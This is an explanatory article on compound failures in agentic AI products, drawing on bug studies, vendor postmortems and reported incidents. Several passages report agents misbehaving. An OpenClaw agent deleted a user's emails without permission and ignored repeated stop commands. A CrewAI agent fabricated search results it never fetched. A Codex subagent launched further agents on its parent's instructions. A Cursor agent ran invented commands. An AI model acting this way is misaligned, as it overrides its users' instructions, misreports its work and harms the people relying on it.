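# How model errors and ordinary software bugs compound in agentic products

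## What an agentic product consists of, and what a compound failure is

An agentic product is software in which a large language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece, takes actions through tools over many steps. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a customer-service system that looks up orders and pays refunds. The model reads text and chooses actions, while conventional code does everything else, including signing users in, storing their conversations, carrying the model's requests to other services and bringing back the results. Such a product can do harm because the model reasoned badly or because the code around it has a bug. In a compound failure, a bug and a bad inference by the model together cause harm, though either alone might have had little consequence.

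### One request, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop runs an agent for its customers, and a customer types that she returned a lamp last week and wants her £40 back.

The website first checks who she is and opens a session, a record that ties her messages to her account and to whatever she wrote earlier. The shop probably rents the service from a vendor with many other customers. Each customer is a tenant, and the vendor has to keep one tenant's data away from the rest. In a typical bug, the software reuses a session identifier or fails to retire it, so her message lands in somebody else's conversation. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 fault reports from software that links agents to other services. The faults include stale and reused identifiers, as well as identifiers that intermediate software had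 stripped out.

The next part is the harness, the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tool calls and stores its history. The context is everything the model can read at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, assembles it. The harness sends general instructions, tool definitions, a note on the agent's permissions, the project's own instructions, the current folder and, last, the user's message. Codex sends the whole history again with each new request. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. In the lamp example, the context would hold the refund policy, the order record and the conversation.

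Bugs in this assembly leave something out or put something wrong in. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) gives a small example from SmolAgents, a toolkit for building agents. SmolAgents' built-in instructions told a managing agent to pass work to its team in a field named "request", but the software expected "task", so delegation failed.

Processing a long context takes a lot of computation. The provider therefore stores the computation in a prompt cache and reuses it when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. Bolin reports that an early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match, so the servers had to repeat the work. A bug like that adds delay and expense but doesn't change the answer.

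A fault in the model server can change the answer. The server runs the model on graphics processors and keeps intermediate results for many people's requests in one shared region of memory. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 past bugs in how two popular open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, manage that memory, and its checking tool found eight more. In one SGLang bug, the server released a piece of memory that its cache still pointed to. A second request could then write its own data there, and a later request that began with the cached words would read that data as its own. The server does not crash when this happens. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five such servers and found that over 35% had symptoms other than a crash.

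If nothing has gone wrong so far, the model now produces a request, in a fixed format, to call the refund tool with an order number and the sum of £40. The model cannot issue the refund itself, so the harness reads the request and passes it to a connector, software that lets an agent read from or act in another service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Configuration mistakes are the most common faults in this layer, according to *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026). Ordinary coding errors also occur in tool calls. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The model wrote a valid note to accompany a code change, with some words between backticks. The harness passed the note to the operating system's command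 interpreter, which treated those words as a command and dropped them from the text.

For the refund to go through, the connector must send the payment service a credential, usually a token, which is a secret string that proves what its holder may do. Tokens expire, and Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, found a strong association between failed authentication and code that mishandles token renewal. A token can also permit too much, such as refunds on any order when the job concerns only one, and nobody is likely to notice until something uses the extra permissions.

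The payment service, the outside system in this example, then moves the money. Outside systems have their own bugs and may, for example, hold a stale copy of a record or suppress an error. Shah and colleagues cite the data platform MindsDB, which failed to pass on errors from a deletion.

Finally, the harness appends the result to the context and calls the model again. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. An error can enter each time a result is returned. Owotogbe and colleagues found connectors that reported success after the tool had failed, and one that returned empty results for certain addresses containing underscores, even though matching notes existed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, which come with an explicit error message, from quiet failures, which return something that looks normal but is wrong,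 stale or incomplete.

### The counterfactual test

An ordinary bug is a fault in conventional code or configuration that would be a fault whichever model the product used. A model error is a wrong inference, an invented fact or an unwise action that the model produces. A compound failure is harm that would have been absent or much smaller if either the bug or the model error had not occurred.

To apply the definition, we ask whether the harm from an event would have been much smaller without the bug, and whether the harm from that same event would have been much smaller without the model error. Accident investigators commonly reason this way. Ruiz-Tagle, of the University of Maryland, cites the reports on two airliner accidents, Asiana Flight 214 and USAir Flight 1016, which used "but for" statements about pilot training and about the crew's judgment of the weather.

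The lamp example would involve a pure bug if the payment connector sent every refund twice. The agent would correctly request £40, but the customer would get £80. Fixing the connector would prevent the loss. The model would have made no error, and a clerk pressing a refund button would have caused the same loss.

Suppose all the software works, and the context contains both the shop's rule that returns close after 30 days and an order date 90 days ago. If the model approves the refund anyway, that is a pure model error. Perhaps the shop should have enforced the rule in code, but the absence of a safeguard that nobody designed is not an ordinary bug. If it counted as one, nearly every model error would be a compound failure.

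As an example of a compound failure, suppose the agent is now asked to delete customer accounts that have never placed an order. The order database is overloaded, and the connector returns an empty list instead of an error. The agent concludes that 2,000 accounts are unused and deletes them, although the same context contains a message that one of those customers sent that morning about her lamp. The agent would keep the accounts if the connector returned their orders, or if the model noticed that a customer with a lamp must have placed an order.

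Whether the model made an error depends on that message. Without it, and if the connector had returned empty lists for only a handful of accounts, it would be hard to say what the model did wrong, because a careful person looking at the same screen would have deleted those accounts too. The sensible standard for judging model error is a competent operator with the same information, not an all-knowing one. Exactly what counts as an error by that standard is open to argument.

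In practice, people disagree about whether the model or the harness is at fault. Chen and colleagues studied 255 bug reports from four agent projects in which the failure depended on a particular response from the model. In 168 of them, users submitted a repair to the harness or complained about the harness. Developers merged a harness repair in 62 cases, attributed the problem to the model in 39 and took no clear position in 116. One user wanted Codex to check whether a file had changed before overwriting it; an OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem should be fixed in the model. Under the counterfactual test, if either change would have saved the file, both faults were causes. Which one to repair is a separate question of cost and reliability.

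### Why the combination differs from a conventional software failure

Conventional programs often stop on bad input. Code that expects a number and finds an empty field raises an exception, the job halts, and somebody gets an error log. This crude response limits the damage. A language model has no equivalent stopping point. Given a gap or a record that does not fit, it tends to produce a plausible continuation, and an agentic product then acts on that continuation. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses the term silent ingestion for cases where an agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging it.

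The contrast with conventional code has limits. One fault tested in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* shifted a returned number by 20 to 60 percent but kept its type and shape, and much conventional code would have let that through as well. Unlike fixed code, a model can also detect that a figure makes no sense when nobody wrote a check for it. The difference is greatest when data are missing, malformed or contradictory, because a conventional program would have halted.

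The effect of a model's error depends heavily on the harness. Chen and colleagues found cases in which a model supplied a tool with arguments that the software did not handle. LangChain, a toolkit that often passes on the underlying exception, crashed in 11 of its 12 cases. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model for another attempt, and in 13 of its 29 cases the agent kept repeating the failing step in a loop.

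Bugs and model errors interact in three directions. In one, a bug degrades the model's input or its computation. In a report collected by Chen and colleagues, Codex had edited several files in a Java project when compaction produced a summary that omitted the edits. The agent then behaved as if it had just started, made a new plan and waited for the user. The two faults are not independent, because fixing the summary would probably prevent the agent's mistake too. Memory bugs in the model server are the extreme case, because they corrupt the computation that produces the wrong inference, and some of them could fairly be called pure bugs.

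A model can also hide or misread a bug. An agent built with the toolkit CrewAI returned what looked like search results, though its web-search tool had never run. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the model, which wrote the results itself. If a bug had blocked the tool, the output could have looked the same, and the user would have had no reason to look for the bug.

The model's response to a bug can also make the harm worse. Say the payment connector pays the £40 refund but reports a timeout. The bug alone would produce one correct payment and a confusing message. A cautious agent checks the account or hands the matter to a person, but a persistent one tries the refund again, then issues store credit, then makes a bank transfer, and the customer ends up with £160.

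In a single failure, the software can give the model confusing input, and the model's response can then multiply the problem. For example, Codex once gave a subordinate agent a copy of its parent's history, with a note that the next message would contain the subordinate's own task. The subordinate ignored the note, took the parent's instructions as its own and started launching more agents.

### How common bugs are in agent software

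A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough picture of the ordinary software bugs in agentic products. It analysed 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks that developers use to build agents: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. General programming faults, such as unhandled cases and wrong values, accounted for 52% of the bugs. Faults specific to agents, including mismatches with a model's interface and mishandled context, made up 22%. Another 12% were documentation errors, and 11% were problems with dependencies or the computing environment. The most common symptom was a crash or error message (54%), followed by failure to start (11%) and unexpected output (10%).

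In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) studied bugs in the agents people had built, using 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Logic bugs were the most common type, at 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. The leading root cause on both sites was incorrect control flow, meaning code that runs the wrong steps or checks the wrong condition, though unmet or conflicting software requirements were almost as common on Stack Overflow. Crashes were again the main effect, at 60.6% and 47% respectively, while incorrect output accounted for about 15 to 17%.

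Neither study measures how often agents fail in use. Developers report the failures they notice, and crashes are easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues excluded cases in which the code worked as intended but the model failed, and they acknowledge that their sample of resolved reports omits silent and unreported failures.

Chen and colleagues found that 8.4% of the 3,037 actively discussed reports they examined by hand described bugs that depended on the model's response. This category is broader than compound failure, because the model's behaviour need not be wrong, but it is the closest thing to a count of compound failures so far. Silent errors, in which the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result, outnumbered crashes by 108 to 71. The balance varied widely between projects. In LangChain, 37 of 47 such bugs caused a crash and five were silent. In Codex, which users run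 as a finished product, two of 82 caused a crash and 56 were silent.

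## Caching, context and serving faults that change how the model behaves

An agentic product can get noticeably worse even when its model hasn't changed. The harness may send the model less of its own history or give it less time to think. The servers may route a request to a badly configured machine or make a mistake when turning the model's calculations into text. Users see only that the agent has started losing track of earlier work or making careless mistakes.

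Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such episodes involving its Claude models. In August and September 2025, three server faults degraded Claude's answers. In March and April 2026, three changes to the product around the model degraded Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One of these changes was an attempt to save money on prompt caching.

### What the prompt cache saves

Claude Code, like Codex, resends the whole context every turn and relies on the prompt cache to avoid reprocessing it. If a line near the top changes, the server recomputes everything after that line, as Anthropic describes in *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

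Caching saves a lot of money. Providers charge by the token, which here means a word or short piece of text, not a credential as earlier. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, reading text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models. Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price if the entry is to last five minutes, and twice the normal price for an hour. If a conversation has reached 100,000 tokens, the next request costs about as much as 10,000 tokens of fresh input with a cache hit, or 125,000 with a miss that rewrites the text to the five-minute cache. On Claude Opus 5.5, which discounts cache reads further, that single step costs 2 cents with a hit and 50 cents with a miss, and an agent may take hundreds of steps.

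The Claude Code team builds its whole harness around the cache and treats a low hit rate as an incident, according to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026). The team had broken the cache before, once by putting a detailed timestamp in the opening instructions and once by listing tools in an inconsistent order. OpenAI also made the tool-ordering mistake in Codex.

### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

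Users complained about Claude Code for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the complaints to three changes. Developers who called the models directly, rather than through Claude Code or its sister products, did not have these problems.

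| Change | In force | Nature of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Product decision |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Bug in carrying out a reasonable decision |
| Length limits on the model's text | 16 to 20 April | Product decision |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. On the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in Anthropic's tests but was much faster, so the company made it the default. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices that the setting could be changed, but most users didn't change it, and the company eventually reversed the decision.

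Anthropic added the length limits because Opus 4.7, a new model, tended to write too much. The model was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Neither change was an ordinary bug, since the software did what its designers intended, but they misjudged how the model would perform under the new settings.

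The change of 26 March did contain a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can later read why it made an earlier edit. When a session has been idle for an hour, its cache entry has expired and the server must reprocess the whole history anyway. Anthropic's engineers decided to drop the old reasoning at that point to make the first request shorter and cheaper. Claude Code was then supposed to go back to sending the reasoning in full. Instead, it repeated the instruction to clear old reasoning on every later turn, so each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

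A developer might come back from lunch and ask the agent to rename a database field throughout a project. The agent works out that one file must keep the old name because another company's program reads that file, so it leaves the file alone. A few turns later, the history still contains the edits and shows one file with the old name, but the agent's reasoning is missing. Renaming the field in that file too would now look like sensible tidying.

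The bug could take effect sooner if the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool. The harness counted the message as a new turn and removed even the reasoning behind the work in progress, and the agent continued without it. Users reported that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

Users also reported reaching their usage limits too quickly, and Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible. Removing a block of reasoning changes the history from that point on, so the server can't reuse the computation it stored for the rest and has to redo it.

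The software developer Simon Willison disagreed with Anthropic that idle sessions were a corner case, at least in his own use. Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions that he had left open and estimated that he spent more time in such "stale" sessions than in new ones.

It is hard to say how much of the resulting trouble counts as model error. A competent programmer who had lost her notes would also repeat some work, but she would probably notice they were missing and reread the code before changing it. If the agent instead guessed and damaged a file, that was a compound failure, because the bug and the guess together caused the harm. Anthropic described symptoms but no individual cases, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

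### What a model loses with its earlier reasoning

Anthropic did not publish a figure for how much the bug reduced quality, but an experiment on another model gives some idea of the possible effect. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, tested its M2 model with and without the reasoning from earlier turns. Without it, the score fell from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and from 87 to 64 on Tau^2, which simulates customer service with tools. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the score fell only from 69.4 to 67.2.

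Coding agents may lose more than that last result suggests. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* summarises a later MiniMax report in which software engineering was among the tasks that suffered most. OpenAI also found that GPT-5's score on the retail part of a customer-service benchmark rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers switched to an interface that passes earlier reasoning back to the model, as The Decoder reported. These figures come from companies that sell the models and recommend the practice, but they all point the same way.

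Other developers' products have often lost reasoning too, through ordinary integration mistakes. MiniMax said that many applications failed to send its M2 model's earlier reasoning back to the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). It blamed a widely used OpenAI interface that could not pass the reasoning back, and developers who left out that step when using interfaces that supported it.

The providers have since changed how they treat altered histories. OpenAI's interface for GPT-6.2 drops reasoning after certain edits to the conversation, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that answers may then get worse and that the model may use more tokens repeating earlier work. Anthropic now returns an error in many such cases. Its *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the instructions, tools and messages before a block of reasoning are the same as when the model produced it. The check applies to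 every account on the newest models, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several others. Anthropic introduced it to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, but a developer whose harness accidentally rewrites history will also get an error.

The check probably would not have caught the April bug. Claude Code had asked Anthropic's servers to clear the reasoning, and according to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing on the server side does not trigger the error.

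### When only the bill changes

A cache miss alone should not change an answer, because the server only repeats an earlier calculation. The April bug changed the agent's behaviour because it also removed text from the context. An incident at LiteLLM three months later shows what happens when the text stays in the context.

LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that companies place between their agents and the model providers. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Incident Report*, trace the problem to a new Claude Code feature that, from May 2026, inserted instructions from the harness partway through a conversation. Older models on Amazon's cloud rejected these instructions with an error. Claude Code was supposed to avoid sending them to older models, but it identified a model's version by its name, and some companies had given their models custom names, such as "bedrock-claude". One customer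 wrote a patch that moved all such instructions to the top of the request. The errors stopped, and LiteLLM included the patch in its 4 July release.

Claude Code added a new instruction about every three turns, and the patch put each one near the beginning of the request, so the conversation after that point no longer matched the cache. The answers remained correct, but customers who reported the problem saw their cache hit rates fall from about 90% to between 25% and 45% and their daily spending double or triple.

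The prices above roughly account for the bills. At a 90% hit rate, with every miss written to the five-minute cache, the average input token costs 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215 times the normal price. At 45% it costs 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 1.25 = 0.73 times the normal price, which is 3.4 times as much. Total spending rose less than that, presumably because the bill also includes output tokens, which caching does not make cheaper.

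One customer noticed the higher costs on 6 July and reported them on 8 July, and LiteLLM released a fix two days later. This bug involved no model error. LiteLLM's tests had missed it, but it was easier to find than the April bug because a customer could compare one week's bill with the previous week's.

### When a summary loses an instruction

Compaction replaces the history with a summary written by the model, which removes far more text than the April bug did. In an example in *Context editing*, about 100,000 tokens shrink to 2,000 or 3,000. Anthropic advises against relying on compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), which describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex, reports that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.

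In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described how an AI agent had started deleting her email without permission, apparently because of compaction. She was using OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that people run on their own computers, and had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Her screenshots show her telling the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 in the evening while it continued to issue commands. She could not halt it from her phone and ran to the computer to shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the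 keys to her emails*.

This explanation comes from Yue herself, and the AI Incident Database attributes it to her in *Incident 1542*. It is plausible but incomplete. She had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but told another user that she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new messages telling it to stop. The harness may not have delivered them to the model in time, or the model may not have followed them.

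If the summary did drop her instruction, that was a limit of the design more than a bug. Any summary that cuts a conversation to a few percent of its length will leave things out, and the software worked as designed. The model made the error by leaving out the most important sentence in the conversation. Anthropic's standard summary request asks specifically for the user's constraints and preferences, but whether the summary includes them still depends on the model.

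A harness can reduce that dependence. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads the project's instruction file from disk after a compaction, so a rule in that file returns word for word, while a rule the user typed into the conversation remains only if the summary includes it. A safer design for an email agent would require the user's approval in the code that deletes messages, where a summary could not remove the requirement.

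### The serving faults of August and September 2025

The faults described so far change what the model reads. The server can also mishandle a correct request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults, which overlapped for several weeks.

The earliest fault began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error started sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model that could read up to a million tokens at once. Those requests got worse answers. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

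About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A small error rate can affect that many people because an agent sends so many requests. At a steady 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). The actual requests were not independent, because routing was "sticky". After one request reached the wrong server, the user's next ones would probably go there too. Some people therefore had problems for a whole session while colleagues doing the same work noticed nothing.

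The other two faults affected how the server chooses tokens. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Before picking, it discards unlikely tokens using a method called top-p sampling. It keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1.

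On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few users who asked questions in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The last fault did the opposite and could remove the most likely token altogether. In the furniture shop example, the model is about to write the amount of the refund. The customer is owed £40, and the model gives that amount a fairly high probability. The numbers here are invented.

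| Next token after "£" | Model's probability | Chance after top-p at 0.99 | Chance if the top token drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.900 | 90.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.050 | 5.0% | 52.6% |
| 400 | 0.030 | 3.0% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| 14 | 0.005 | 0% | 0% |

Normally the first four tokens stay on the shortlist, since their combined probability reaches 0.995, and the server picks 40 about nine times in ten. If the fault removes 40 and leaves the other three, the refund will be wrong, and there is nearly a one in three chance that the customer gets £400. The model made no mistake, since it gave the right answer a probability of 90%. In a chat the model might go on to correct the figure, but in a tool call the wrong figure may go straight to the payment service.

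Anthropic's engineers had run into the fault in December 2024, when they found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the model was set to always choose it. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, had converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. At 16 bits, 0.4512 and 0.4508 round to the same value, so two tokens could be tied in one step while one ranked higher in another. When the steps ranked the tokens differently, the most likely one could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

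In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed what it believed was a proper fix for the first bug and removed the workaround, not knowing that the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the server used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to be inaccurate only about the least likely tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Anthropic confirmed that this affected Haiku 3.5, a small model, and suspected it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

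Codex had a milder fault of the same kind. OpenAI restricts which tokens the model may choose so that its output fits a required format. A bug in that restriction produced sequences unlike anything the model normally writes, and some answers switched language mid-sentence as a result. Tibo says the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

In both of Anthropic's episodes, users noticed the faults before the company's own tests detected them. Complaints about the 2025 faults began in early August, but the company did not open an investigation until late that month. In 2026 it started looking into reports in early March and resolved the last problem on 20 April. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company's public statements during that period at first implied that nothing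 was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

Noise in evaluations can hide these faults. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the agent has an independent 70% chance of solving each. Chance alone typically moves the score by about two percentage points between runs, so a real drop of three points is easy to miss. Faults that affect few requests are even harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server, where the success rate is 50% instead of 70%, the overall score falls by 0.16 of a point. No ordinary benchmark run would detect that, even though the affected users would have good reason to complain.

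Claude also recovered from some of the errors, which Anthropic gives as one reason its evaluations in 2025 didn't show the problems users were describing. An agent that writes a line of broken code, sees the test fail and fixes the line will still pass the evaluation. But the user waits longer and pays for more tokens, and on another task the agent may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its staff can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers had complaints but few examples of the conversations that had gone wrong. The sampling fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could fail once and then work, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

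Overlapping faults made the reports contradictory. In 2025 the three bugs affected different models and hardware at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change in how the company distributed requests. In 2026 the three changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline.

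Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to find. One was a change to message queuing that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Measurements by users were not much clearer. Dave Kennedy, the head of the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, a figure that Nolan repeats. Anthropic's 3% is the effect of one instruction on one evaluation, while Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks in its own use of the product. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from either how much worse Claude Code became for a typical user.

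Complaints don't always lead to a large bug. When Codex users reported a decline in autumn 2025, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. They tested every recent version of the program, compared types of hardware and reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model. Tibo reports that they found several small problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware, but no single cause that would explain a steady decline. Changes in how people used Codex, with more compactions and more tools connected, may have been part of the explanation.

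The April bug had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code changes and gave them the other repositories they needed to understand the changes. Opus 4.7, then its newest model, found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. The engineers already knew these changes contained a bug, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on ordinary code. The extra repositories were probably important, because the fault lay in how Claude Code and Anthropic's servers worked together. LiteLLM's reviewers had a similar problem with the customer's patch. Neither the human reviewer nor the AI review tools knew why Claude Code had started sending instructions in the middle of a conversation, and the change looked harmless to all of them.

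## Session mix-ups, and invented text mistaken for them

Users of AI products sometimes get a reply that seems to contain somebody else's work, such as a stranger's file names or the answer to a question they never asked. The software may have sent them another customer's data, or the model may have made the text up. The two can look identical on the screen, but only a leak exposes another customer's data, and the company then has to find and warn that customer.

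### How cancelled requests exposed ChatGPT users' data

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains in detail a real leak in which the model played no part. It traces the March 2023 incident to redis-py, an open-source library that connects Python programs to a fast data store called Redis. OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis so that its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request.

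The library keeps a pool of open connections and lends them out as needed. On each connection, requests go into one queue and responses come out of another. The program matches them by order alone, so it assumes that the next response belongs to the request it has just sent. A cancelled request breaks that assumption:

1. Ann opens her account page. The server borrows a connection and asks Redis for her details.
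2. Ann closes the page before the answer arrives, so the server cancels the request. The library puts the connection back in the pool with Ann's details still on their way.
3. Ben opens his account page, and his request gets the same connection.
4. The server takes the first response it finds there, which is Ann's, and shows it to Ben.

Usually the mismatch caused a server error, and Ben would have had to try again. The leak happened only when the leftover data was the type the server expected, for example when both requests asked for account details.

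At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of someone else's new conversation. Over nine hours, the bug may also have exposed billing details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in that period. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a card, but not the full card number. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached a stranger. This could happen only if a subscriber opened a confirmation email meant for someone else or visited the subscription page during those hours.

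OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. A check like that catches a mix-up whatever caused it. On 25 March, drago-balto (2023) reported in *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state* that an earlier fix to the library was incomplete, and the maintainers had to fix the underlying problem again.

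This was purely a software bug by the counterfactual test, since an online bookshop using the same library could have leaked its customers' details in the same way. An agent could add to the damage by acting on the stranger's record. That is one reason to worry about leaks through connectors, such as the 2025 leak at the work-management company Asana.

Mix-ups between model replies would also be harder to catch than those in OpenAI's cache. Most of the cache errors stopped the request because the data had the wrong type, but model replies are all text, so a swapped reply wouldn't trigger that kind of error. An anonymous developer has described a provider's gateway that mishandled a preliminary "go ahead" signal from the server and fell one response behind. Each caller then received the answer to the previous caller's prompt. The developer didn't name the provider, so we can't check the story,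 but the mechanism is plausible.

### A reported leak that was an invention

In May 2025 a security researcher reported to OpenAI that its service was revealing other people's chats. The researcher had been using gpt-4o-transcribe, a speech-to-text model, on recordings close to its 1,500-second limit. The model returned passages of varying length, in several languages and on unrelated subjects, instead of a transcript or an error message.

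The researcher had good reasons to suspect a leak. The passages read like replies from real conversations, and some referred to a question the user had supposedly asked. One was a detailed financial report, with Cyrillic headings, on an obscure company in Kazakhstan. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same report without web search, it replied that it had no financial statements for the company. The researcher concluded that the report must have come from a real user's session with web search turned on.

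OpenAI's security team replied on 16 July, the day after the researcher published a warning. It said it had already fixed the bug, which had reduced audio above certain limits to an empty query without raising an error. With nothing to transcribe, the model picked a first token more or less at random, then a second that fitted the first, and continued until it had a complete reply. A text that starts as a company report naturally continues with headings and ratios.

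The figures in the report supported this explanation. Most were round numbers, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000, and the ones the researcher checked did not match public filings or press reports. The researcher accepted OpenAI's account and apologised for calling the report a leak.

The test with ChatGPT had been misleading. A chat model may admit that it doesn't know the answer to a direct question, but that doesn't show what it will write when it receives no question. Many chat models, given only the marker that opens a user's turn, will write a plausible question and then answer it, and researchers have used this to produce training data. This behavior would also explain why some of the passages referred to a user's question.

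In this small compound failure, the software lost the recording without reporting an error, and the model invented text where a human typist would have typed nothing. Experiments with faulty tools have shown that agents do something similar when a tool returns nothing useful. The damage was a bad transcript and a false alarm. But OpenAI took seven weeks to give a substantive answer, and during that time the researcher reasonably believed that strangers' chats were leaking.

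### Foreign files in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. In 2026 several users reported that the agent had abruptly switched to what looked like a stranger's project.

In *Cross-session content leakage*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a Windows user asked about a serial port problem. The reply contained Mac file paths, terminal output and error logs unrelated to the user's work. The agent treated parts of this text as commands and ran them on the user's machine.

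Cursor's staff replied that the model had invented the material. They traced the request and found that it had run on one host under one user, with no other sessions mixed in. They also argued that a real leak would have contained paths to real files, whereas every foreign path had produced an error such as "File not found".

The trace is useful evidence, but the argument about the file paths is weak. The agent looked for the files on the user's computer. If the text had come from a stranger's session, the files would have been on the stranger's computer, and the search would have failed too. The errors therefore show only that the agent didn't open anyone else's files.

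Even the trace, which shows the user and host that Cursor's records connect with the request, may not settle the matter. In the SGLang bug that Cheong and colleagues describe, the model server could read one customer's data while processing another's request, and a log of users and hosts might still look normal.

The user accepted that a hallucination was possible but objected that customers had no way to verify it, and that Cursor seemed to give the same answer to everyone who reported the problem. Staff conceded that the two explanations look the same to the user. They also agreed that running invented commands was a problem and logged it separately. The foreign paths in this case did not exist, but an invented command can do damage if it names a folder that does.

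In July, canardleteer described a similar episode in more detail in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*. The agent was working on a Rust program on a Linux machine. Without any new message from the user, it tried to read a file in a particular Mac user's home folder. It then searched an archive folder with a Chinese name, tried some Windows paths and wrote a design document in Chinese for a PHP application.

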